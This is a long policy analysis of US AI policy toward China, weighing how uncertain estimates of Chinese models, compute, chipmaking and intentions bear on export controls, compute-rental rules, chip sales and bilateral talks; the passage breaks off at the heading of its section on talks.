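# AI policy toward China when estimates of its AI capacity may be wrong

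## What is being estimated, and which policies depend on it

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and each government considers the other's progress when making policy. The US government restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, has begun to restrict the rental of computing power to Chinese companies abroad, and opened a dialogue on AI with China in 2026. American officials base these policies partly on how strong they believe China's AI to be, but their estimates differ, so some must be wrong.

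Estimates of how far a Chinese model trails American ones can differ by months. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4, a language model that answers questions and writes computer code. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, compared it with American models. Based on the test scores DeepSeek had published, CAISI found V4 about as capable as American models that were then two months old. Based on its own tests, CAISI found V4 level with a model released eight months earlier. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, puts V4 roughly three to six months behind. Anyone can download and examine V4, but much of what governments want to know about Chinese AI is far harder to examine.

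### How developers build and run a model

A language model is a very large formula whose output depends on numbers called parameters, or weights. The larger version of DeepSeek's V4 has 1.6 trillion of them. During training, the model predicts text one fragment, or token, at a time, and a program adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. DeepSeek trained the larger V4 on 33 trillion tokens, then trained it further on particular skills such as mathematics and programming. Running a model means applying the finished parameters to a user's request. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic before the model has any users, while the arithmetic needed to run it grows with the number of users.

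AI chips are processors that do many multiplications at once, which is most of the work of training and running AI models. Most developers prefer chips designed by the American company Nvidia. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, and analysts count it in chips or in total arithmetic operations. Since one chip may be many times as powerful as another, they often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total computing power.

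A developer can have enough compute to train a model but too little to run it for customers. Chris McGuire, a former official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out in the Council's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that DeepSeek had admitted it lacked the chips to offer the larger V4 model to most customers.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The leading American companies sell access to theirs but keep the parameters private. V4 and most of the strong Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters and run them on suitable hardware, so CAISI could test V4 on chips of its own choosing. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, McGuire noted that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is too large for a laptop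 or desktop computer and needs data-centre chips, almost all of which come from American firms. He also said the main worry about open weights is that users can remove a model's safeguards relatively easily.

Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which saves much of the cost of working out good answers independently. American companies distil their own models to make smaller versions, but their terms of service forbid rivals to distil them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

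How much of China's AI progress comes from distillation is disputed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories had made real innovations of their own (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). But people familiar with the Chinese company Z.AI told Reuters that its next large model was late partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). If a Chinese model owes much of its skill to an American one, its test scores are a poor guide to what its developer could do after losing access to the American model.

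### Six things that "China's AI capacity" can mean

The quality of released models gets most of the attention because outsiders can test it. The usual measure is the lag, which is the number of months since the leading country's models first reached the level of the other country's best current model. Other measures give a different impression. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The percentage gap can shrink while the lag does not, even if both are measured accurately, because two models that each answer nearly every question on a test will score almost the same however many months separate them.

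CAISI's comparison covers only publicly released models, and companies in both countries have others in training, in testing or in internal use. The measured lag therefore depends partly on how long each country's companies wait to release a finished model. If American developers waited six months and Chinese developers waited one, China would look five months closer to the United States than it is. If American developers released sooner than Chinese developers, China would look further behind than it is.

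China's compute is hard to count because some Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centres and smugglers bring others into the country. An analyst who counted only lawfully imported chips would miss both. The Chinese company Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major models, and people familiar with the company told The Business Times that it expects a gap of twelve months or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely.

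China's ability to make chips determines how fast its stock can grow if foreign supply stops. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so they use older ones and produce many faulty chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), judged Chinese chipmakers "probably many years behind". Chan also expects individual Chinese chips to keep lagging behind foreign ones, but adds that Huawei and others make up some of the difference by wiring hundreds of weaker chips together, and that Chinese suppliers already had 41 percent of their home market for AI chips in 2025.

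Estimates also cover how far AI has spread through the economy and the armed forces. Michael Horowitz, another fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks this is the most important area of competition, since a cheap and adequate model in wide use can add more to a country's wealth or military strength than the best model used by only a few. Chinese models have more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. Downloads are a rough proxy because they do not record who uses a model or for what, and there is no comparable public count for military use.

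Intentions are the hardest item to measure. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers are not pursuing artificial general intelligence, a system able to match people across most intellectual work, and mainly want AI as a tool for factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. But some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about general intelligence. Beijing's priorities could also change much faster than its chip factories can.

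Estimates of China's AI capacity involve six quantities, so one person can overestimate some and underestimate others, and one error can cause the other. American officials assert that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips; DeepSeek's report does not name the chips. If the officials are right, an observer who believed DeepSeek had few good chips would underestimate its compute, and would then overestimate its engineers' skill to explain how they built such a good model. The two errors would cancel out in explaining V4's quality, but they would point policy in the wrong direction, because tighter enforcement achieves little if Chinese engineers can do without the chips but could achieve a lot if they depend on smuggled ones.

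### Three families of policy

Export controls are rules that require a government licence to sell listed goods, here AI chips and chipmaking machines, to listed buyers. The United States has applied them to advanced chips for China since October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly. In November 2026 the most advanced chip that a Chinese company could buy with a licence was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as second-tier. The policy depends mainly on estimates of China's stock of compute and its ability to make chips. It works to the extent that Chinese developers are short of compute and cannot soon make up the shortfall at home. Estimates of model quality also matter, because officials and analysts treat the lag of Chinese models behind American ones as a sign of whether the controls are working.

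Compute governance means steering AI development by tracking, limiting or setting conditions on access to compute. It can cover a government's own companies as well as foreign ones, and it extends to how chips are used after they are sold. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is both an export control and a form of compute governance. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that suppliers anywhere in the world need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of chip speed. An H100 rates a little under 16,000, so the limit corresponds to roughly 760 H100-equivalents. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security,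 or BIS (2026), wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting around the sales restrictions by renting compute. The threshold depends on an estimate of how much a developer can do with a given amount of compute. Chinese laboratories are working hard to get more out of less compute, and as they succeed, a fixed limit allows them to do more each year.

The third family is bilateral talks. China's commerce ministry announced in September 2026 that the two governments had held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another round in November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). By Bessent's account, Xi and President Trump also agreed in November that humans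 should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Talks depend heavily on judgements of intentions, and anything beyond an exchange of views also depends on verification, which means checking that a party keeps an agreement without relying on its word. Estimates of capacity matter too, because an American negotiator who believes China is years behind will see little reason to accept limits on American companies in return for limits on Chinese ones. A negotiator who believes the two countries are nearly level may think that only a mutual limit would hold either of them back.

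### Betting on an estimate

A government bets on an estimate when it chooses a policy that works well if the estimate is right and badly if it is wrong. Decision theorists call the loss from such a bet regret, which is the difference between what a policy achieves and what the best policy would have achieved, given how things turned out.

A household can buy heating oil in autumn for one euro a litre. It will burn 1,000 litres in a mild winter and 2,000 in a hard one. If it runs out in January, it must pay two euros a litre for more, and it can sell any oil left in spring for fifty cents a litre. If it buys 1,000 litres and the winter is hard, it spends 3,000 euros in all, when buying 2,000 litres in autumn would have cost 2,000, so its regret is 1,000 euros. If it buys 2,000 litres and the winter is mild, it spends 1,500 euros after selling the surplus, when buying 1,000 litres would have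 cost 1,000, so its regret is 500 euros. The household misjudges the weather by the same amount in both cases, but buying too little causes twice the regret. Even if it thinks a mild winter is somewhat more likely, it might reasonably buy 2,000 litres.

Policy toward China has the same structure, with two complications. Nobody can state the regret in euros, because it includes things like military risk and the loss of foreign markets. And Beijing responds to American policy, whereas the weather doesn't depend on how much oil a family buys. Chan argues that export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term and pushed China to build a chip industry that may grow faster as a result. An estimate of Chinese chipmaking that was right when a rule took effect can become too low because of the rule.

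The Chinese government also has to estimate American capacity. American laboratories hold models that they have not released, so Beijing cannot tell from public tests how far ahead they are. McGuire thinks the American lead may be growing because American firms use AI to speed up the development of their next models, and most of that work happens where Chinese analysts cannot see it. Beijing's chip policy also depends on an estimate of its own industry. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China tries to build up its own chip supply. If Chinese planners overestimate their chipmakers, their AI developers will spend years short of compute that they could have bought abroad. If they underestimate them, they will go on relying on a supplier whose government can change the terms at short notice. Under the November rule, for example, data centres that were already providing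 significant compute to Chinese companies when it came in have 90 days to obtain a licence.

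## The case for denying China advanced chips

Supporters of denial want to keep advanced chips, chipmaking machines and rented compute away from Chinese AI developers, and they want Washington to enforce its existing rules more strictly. One of the best known is Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the State Department and on President Biden's National Security Council. In *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, he explains why he thinks Huawei cannot catch Nvidia. The fullest statement of this position from a company is *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models.

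Several bills in Congress would write the policy into law. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (December 2026), McGuire expected Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year. One is the AI Overwatch Act, which would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H200, off the Chinese market for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would ban sales to China of deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. The Chip Security Act would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

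The argument behind these measures has four premises:

1. Compute limits AI progress, so a developer with far less of it cannot keep up for long.
2. China cannot yet make enough good chips to replace American ones.
3. A lead of months matters.
4. Denial costs the United States less than it gains.

### Compute and China's chip supply

Anthropic argues that most of the improvement in AI over the past decade came from using more compute. It disputes that Chinese engineers can make up for missing chips with better algorithms, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute, and because a better algorithm makes every chip more useful, so the developer with more chips gains more. If both countries find the same improvement, the ratio between them stays the same.

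Some of the best evidence for denying China advanced chips comes from Chinese scientists. Congressional testimony published by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes several who spoke at a meeting at Tsinghua University in January 2026. Lin Junyang of Alibaba put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years at 20 percent at most, because of the compute gap. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI thought the gap with the United States might be widening. Anthropic dismisses Chinese officials who call the controls futile because they probably hope to influence Washington. The scientists' remarks also deserve a little suspicion, since a company that wants chips or subsidies from Beijing has a reason to emphasize shortages. Still, the scientists had nothing to gain by helping the American case. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another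 Washington think tank, goes further and claims that without the Biden administration's restrictions, Chinese companies might well have built the first cluster of a million AI chips.

According to a comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans cited by Anthropic, Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese factories lack the most advanced lithography machines and cannot make large quantities of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Matt Pottinger (2026), who was deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, told a House committee that the shortage of advanced chips was "the central bottleneck" keeping China from overtaking the United States.

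David Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the compute advantage over China will last only if American and allied policy preserves it. For this reason, McGuire's testimony to a House subcommittee, *Protecting the Foundation*, gave as much weight to chipmaking machines as to chips. A country that cannot buy chips but can buy the machines will eventually make its own chips.

### What a lead of months is good for

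In July 2026 McGuire estimated that China was six to eight months behind the United States. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, estimated six to nine months, according to Seth (2026) in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Chhabra added that the lead could have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese companies had not distilled American models. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Supporters of denial give several reasons why even a six-month lead could matter a great deal.

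The most concrete argument concerns software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws. The benefit of an American lead depends on how fast people install repairs. A browser updates itself within days, but hospitals and power companies may run old software for years. In early December the US National Security Agency and large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. That upgrade is so large that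 a few extra months would help only organisations that had already started.

The military argument depends even more on speed. Anthropic expects a government that controls a new model to put its abilities into military use in "weeks, not years", and notes that China's armed forces are already buying commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If Anthropic is right, a seven-month lead means several months in which only one side has a given weapon. But armed forces often take two years to test and buy a system, and at that pace the other side will have an equally good model before the first one is in service.

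Supporters also expect a lead to bring bargaining power. Anthropic favours talks with Chinese experts on AI safety but thinks they go best when the United States is far ahead, because Beijing then has more to gain from cooperating. A smaller lead would also push developers in both countries to release models before testing them properly. Anthropic cites no past negotiation as evidence for the bargaining claim, which is the least well supported of the four reasons.

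### AI that speeds up AI research

The last reason is that AI may speed up AI research and so turn a small lead into a large one. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026 that the first country to reach this point would gain a compounding advantage "that may never be closed". The best public evidence on whether this has begun is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal records on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

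METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change, and they guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of it.

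Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that the figure was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests a different cause for Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, which may be the same single step that OpenAI's models took in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast that year, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

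If AI is speeding up AI research, compute matters more than it used to. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Growth in training compute also drives progress, so doubling the overall pace through better algorithms alone means finding them perhaps two to three times as fast. That takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two count equally and compute for experiments stays the same, research output grows with the square root of labour, so finding algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. AI systems that run on chips now supply much of that labour, so a developer with more chips can run both more artificial researchers and more experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, cautions that a shortage of compute for experiments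 could still slow the process later. That would weaken the compounding in both countries, and it would hurt the one with fewer chips more.

When AI progress speeds up, the same lag in time also becomes a larger gap in ability. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend in METR's graph at 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15. If the best Chinese model were always seven months behind, the gap would be about 9 points at the earlier rate and about 17 at the recent rate.

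Suppose instead that Chinese developers still gain 15 points a year while American developers gain 29. After one year the gap is about 23 points, but the lag has grown only from seven months to a little over nine. An official tracking only the lag would see a modest change. But the index does not measure how much a 23-point gap matters in a factory or a war, and a constant lag widens the gap only while the pace is rising.

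### The costs, and the claim that denial is robust

Denial makes American chip companies lose Chinese customers, invites retaliation, and may push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Anthropic disputes the last point. Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 plan and its state chip fund years before the controls, and Chinese chipmakers remain far behind despite the money. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said access to restricted American chips would make a huge difference and dismissed the worry that buying them would slow China's effort to make its own. If the executive is right, selling chips would speed up Chinese AI without making China dependent on American suppliers in the long run.

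Supporters also argue that denying China advanced chips limits what its developers can gain from distillation. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States probably cannot stop distillation altogether. But a distiller still needs compute to do the rest of the training and to serve the finished model to users.

Supporters of denial argue that it works whether China is far behind or close. If China is far behind, denial preserves the American lead. If China is close, they argue, it got there by using the outputs of American models and American chips that it smuggled in or rented abroad, so denial removes the cause of its progress. Their leading example is Moonshot's Kimi K3. The White House says Moonshot trained it on banned American chips in Thailand, and McGuire concludes that China is becoming more reliant on American technology.

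The argument fails if China is close to making comparable chips itself, because denial would then take away little that Chinese developers need, and the United States would still bear the policy's downsides. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, allows a rough test. It compares the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese firms in 2030, under strict controls and under a more permissive policy of renting compute to China through American cloud companies.

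| China's chip production by 2030 | Strict controls | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 17 times | 5 times |
| Grows quickly | 5 times | 3 times |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in both rows, though by much less if Chinese production grows quickly. But the comparison within each row assumes that American policy does not affect Chinese production. If strict controls make it grow quickly, the choice is between strict controls with fast growth and a permissive policy with slow growth, and the American advantage is five to one either way. So the claim that denial is robust depends on controls doing little to speed up Chinese chipmaking.

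The case for denial also depends on enforcement. At a Senate hearing in December, Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting them to China.

### Who gains from the policy

Anthropic would gain commercially from the policies it recommends. Restrictions on chips and distillation would weaken its Chinese competitors, some of which give away models that customers might use instead of paying for Anthropic's. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was ahead of its rivals, preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic has also accepted some costs. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had stopped serving companies anywhere whose majority owner is based in China.

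These interests are a reason to look for evidence from other sources. There is plenty for the first two premises, including the Chinese scientists' own remarks. The evidence that AI is speeding up research is more vulnerable to these interests. METR took no payment, but it relied on data Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic decided what the public could see.

### What the lead is for

Critics object that a lead has no value unless the United States uses it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which abilities the United States should lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would produce military dominance, which also depends on manufacturing, energy and logistics. Chan, in testimony that the Coalition for a Prosperous America reported, asks how the United States will use the time gained from the controls.

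In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that if American developers had a two-year lead, they might spend six months of it making sure their systems were safe. He conceded that the plan might prove futile. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he went further and called on developers to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could catch up. On this view, denying China advanced chips makes such caution possible, because American companies can slow down safely only if Chinese companies cannot overtake them.

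A six-month pause would use up most or all of a six-to-nine-month lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the real US advantage is its compute, about nine times China's, rather than its lead in months. He expects that the United States could give up some months and recover them later, because AI systems running on that compute will do more and more of the research. His plan requires the export controls to hold throughout the slowdown and American developers to agree to slow down. The AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts, as McGuire describes them, would limit what China can buy but would not require any American company to slow down.

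## The case for selling chips and competing for users

Opponents of a complete ban on chip sales to China think it would mainly help Huawei. The best known of them is Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, that Americans should get the newest chips first and in the largest numbers, and that open models matter because researchers can examine and improve them. According to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he told House members that national security requires some limits on sales to China, and that within them America is stronger when its companies compete.

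The Trump administration officials who defended chip sales to China in 2025 also wanted to hold back the best chips. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei with older products (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). The chip on offer then was the H20, a weaker model that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, and a rule followed in January 2026.

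The H200 decision rested on a high estimate of Huawei's capabilities. Officials judged that Huawei already offered systems of comparable power, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's estimates were even higher. In November 2025 he said China was "nanoseconds behind" in AI. He had just failed to win permission to sell the stronger Blackwell chips, as Combs (2025) notes in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington*. In May 2026 he said China had "all the chips they need", according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* (Fox Business, 2026).

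Supporters of denial cite a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The officials' judgement is compatible with that forecast, because a Huawei system may match an Nvidia system even if Huawei makes far too few of them.

### Keeping Chinese developers on American chips

Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a laboratory that moves to Huawei's chips must rewrite and retest much of its software before it runs well. The longer Chinese engineers stay with CUDA, the more tools they build on it and the harder it becomes to switch. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that goes with them (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*).

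Huang argues that if American suppliers cannot sell in China, Huawei gets a protected home market where it can build up its scale, technology and standards before competing abroad. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) quotes him comparing this to 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States made the same mistake. The market figures fit his account. Chan told Congress that Nvidia had more than 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, and that Chinese makers had 41 percent by 2025. But Chan also said that programming Huawei's newest chips is more like programming Nvidia's, which makes switching easier. If that continues, Nvidia's software will do less to keep Chinese developers on its chips, even if Washington allows sales.

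Beijing may not let its companies become dependent on American chips, and the evidence so far is discouraging for advocates of selling them. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* asked how addicted China would be willing to become, and whether the United States could ever use that addiction. OODA Loop, citing the Financial Times, reported that some senior Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark insulting and that Beijing told technology companies to stop ordering H20s. In December 2025, Sacks said that China was refusing the H200 because it wanted to support Huawei and had figured out the American strategy. Beijing was then considering incentives of up to $70 billion for its chip industry.

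Nvidia told American regulators in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted H200 purchases, even where Washington had granted licences. So few chips have been sold that 2026 provides almost no evidence on whether sales create dependence. The restrictions are good evidence, however, that Beijing will limit purchases when it suspects that the sales are meant to make China dependent, so Washington cannot carry out this policy alone.

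### Revenue and rare earths

Designing a new generation of chips costs about the same whether a company sells a thousand of them or a million. Sales to China would therefore help pay for American research, and Huang has estimated that market at $50 billion a year. Nvidia also says "overbroad export controls" help its foreign competitors.

The amounts at stake under present rules are much smaller. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that the H200 could bring Nvidia about $10 billion a year from China if Beijing accepted it. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, H200 shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and the company had included no Chinese sales in its forecasts that spring. Nvidia's research budget does not depend on China today. The argument applies better to Huawei, which earns money for research from the customers Nvidia cannot serve. But if the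 Chinese state is ready to spend tens of billions on its chipmakers, they may not need that money.

Controls may also provoke retaliation. China produces most of the world's rare-earth magnets, which go into cars, machinery and weapons. In spring 2025, after tariffs reached 145 percent on Chinese goods and 125 percent on American ones, the two governments agreed to a truce and then accused each other of breaking it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that China was "slow-rolling" the magnets and that Washington had responded with countermeasures, CNN reported. In July he said that resuming sales of Nvidia's H20 chips was part of the magnets deal, according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025). According to Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick* (2025), the United States offered to lift its H20 controls if China loosened its limits on magnets.

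This episode gives supporters of chip sales a real example of what Beijing can do, and a president who expects to need magnets has reason to be careful. But the dispute began over tariffs, so the episode does not show that chip controls cause retaliation. It also lends a little support to controls. Because the Trump administration had stopped H20 sales, which the Biden administration had allowed, it could offer to permit them again as part of a deal.

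### Winning users

A different argument starts from Chan's view that Beijing wants wide use of AI more than the best model. He thinks the country that gets the most economic and social benefit from AI will win in the long run, and he sees Chinese companies working toward this. They make models cheaper to run, partly because they have few chips. They also give models away, and foreign companies build on them. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are selling cloud services in emerging markets, and Chinese manufacturers are putting AI into cars and robots, where they already have the supply chains.

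If Chan is right, a seven-month lead in the best model is worth less than supporters of denial think, and so is a policy that protects it. The ChinaTalk hosts say the United States would lose political influence to China if other countries relied on Chinese models, applications or cloud services, much as it would if they relied on Huawei's phones.

The argument does not directly imply that chips should be sold, and Chan does not draw that conclusion. He would keep the controls on the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and pay more attention to electricity for data centres, computing power for universities, and financial incentives for American companies to release strong open-weight models. Serving users also takes compute, so a chip shortage slows both the training of new models and the spread of AI inside China.

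Chip supply matters much less abroad. A company in Nairobi or San Francisco that downloads Qwen runs it on its own or rented hardware, so Alibaba needs no extra chips to gain the customer. Export controls therefore have little effect on the competition for these users. The United States would have to offer models they prefer or keep Chinese models out of its own market.

### The open letter of July 2026

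Washington was considering such a restriction in July 2026. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) lists the treatment of Chinese open-weight models at home among three hard questions for American policymakers, along with access to the best American models and the spread of American AI abroad. On 24 July, eight days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir published an open letter defending open-weight models. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Huang shared it in his first post on X. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, even though both sell mostly closed models, but Anthropic did not.

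Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) contains the full text and the list of signers, who numbered more than 270 by 3 August. The signers asked policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to compute, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They defended distillation as an ordinary technique and wanted narrow legal and commercial remedies when a company unlawfully extracts value from a closed model. They conceded that a developer cannot recall weights after release, but argued that defenders against AI-assisted attacks need capable models too.

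The letter mentions neither China nor chip exports, so signing it is not evidence that a company favours selling chips to Beijing. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody in Washington was trying to ban open-weight models as such, and that officials were worried about Chinese models, most of which are open. That distinction is fair, but a ban on Chinese models would still remove many of the strongest open models from the American market. Some companies were vague about such a ban. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's Greg Brockman praised "access" and a wide choice of models but did not directly oppose a ban.

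Nvidia gains from open models no matter who makes them because, as The State of AI points out, thousands of companies running their own models buy far more chips than five large providers would. A Chinese model that anyone can download therefore competes with OpenAI and Anthropic while creating customers for Nvidia. Microsoft, which also signed, sells closed models and hosts open ones. Nvidia's interest in chip sales is even more obvious. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of raising his company's profits at the expense of national security, and *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records senators of both parties pressing the same concern. Nvidia's position has not been steady. In the eleven days between Huang's resignation and his reinstatement in late 2026, the company announced that it had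 stopped shipping H200s to China.

### Can China be both dependent and self-sufficient?

Advocates of selling chips to China argue that their policy makes sense whether or not China can make its own. If it can, refusing to sell achieves nothing and American companies lose a market. If it cannot, sales make Chinese developers dependent on a supplier that Washington controls, which gives Washington leverage.

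Lutnick made both halves of this argument in a single interview. Quartz reported him saying that China was "more than capable of building their own" chips and that the United States should stay a step ahead so that China keeps buying. These claims conflict if China will soon have enough good chips whatever Washington does, because its dependence on American chips could not last. They are compatible if China would reach that point quickly under a ban but slowly if it could buy from Nvidia.

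An invented example shows how long such a policy might take to work. Suppose Chinese factories make 100 units of compute in the first year. If the United States bans chip sales, their output grows by 100 units a year. If it allows sales, China buys 200 units a year, but its own output grows by only 50 units a year because Huawei loses customers.

| Year | New compute, ban | New compute, sales | Total so far, ban | Total so far, sales |
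|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 300 | 400 | 600 | 1,050 |
| 5 | 500 | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 9 | 900 | 700 | 4,500 | 4,500 |

Sales give China more new compute each year until the fifth year, and a larger total until the ninth. Because old chips wear out or become obsolete, China's usable stock would fall below what it would have had under a ban sometime between those years. A government that expects AI to change the balance of power within five years should prefer the ban. A government more worried about Huawei's position in ten years might reasonably sell. But the gain depends entirely on sales slowing Chinese chipmaking, and Anthropic thinks they wouldn't. If Anthropic is right, Chinese output grows by 100 units a year under either policy, and sales add another 200 units a year with nothing in return.

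Chinese dependence on American chips would probably last longest if Chinese chips became good before they became plentiful. Chan considers manufacturing capacity the main near-term constraint, so this may well happen. Chinese laboratories would then have decent domestic chips but too few of them, and would still want Nvidia's. However, each chip imported in those years would fill a gap that Chinese factories could not, so the sales that gave the United States leverage would also speed up Chinese progress.

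For the same reason, selling chips works worst if China is held back mainly by a lack of them. The Chinese scientists who blame the compute gap for their poor chances of catching up describe that situation. Representative John Moolenaar made a similar point in a letter objecting to the H200 decision, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which he chairs. He doubted that China could make Huawei's 910C chip in large numbers, or at all. The leverage is also weaker than it sounds, because a threat to cut off supply affects only future purchases, and chips already in Chinese data centres would keep working.

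Sellers also have to keep offering better chips. China shunned the H20 in 2025, and by December Washington was allowing the much stronger H200, which trails Nvidia's newest chips by about 18 months. If the United States keeps its exports about that far behind, Chinese developers will want them only while Chinese chips are worse or too scarce. Once China can make enough comparable chips, the United States must either sell newer ones or give up the dependence it hoped to create.

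## The case for talks and shared limits

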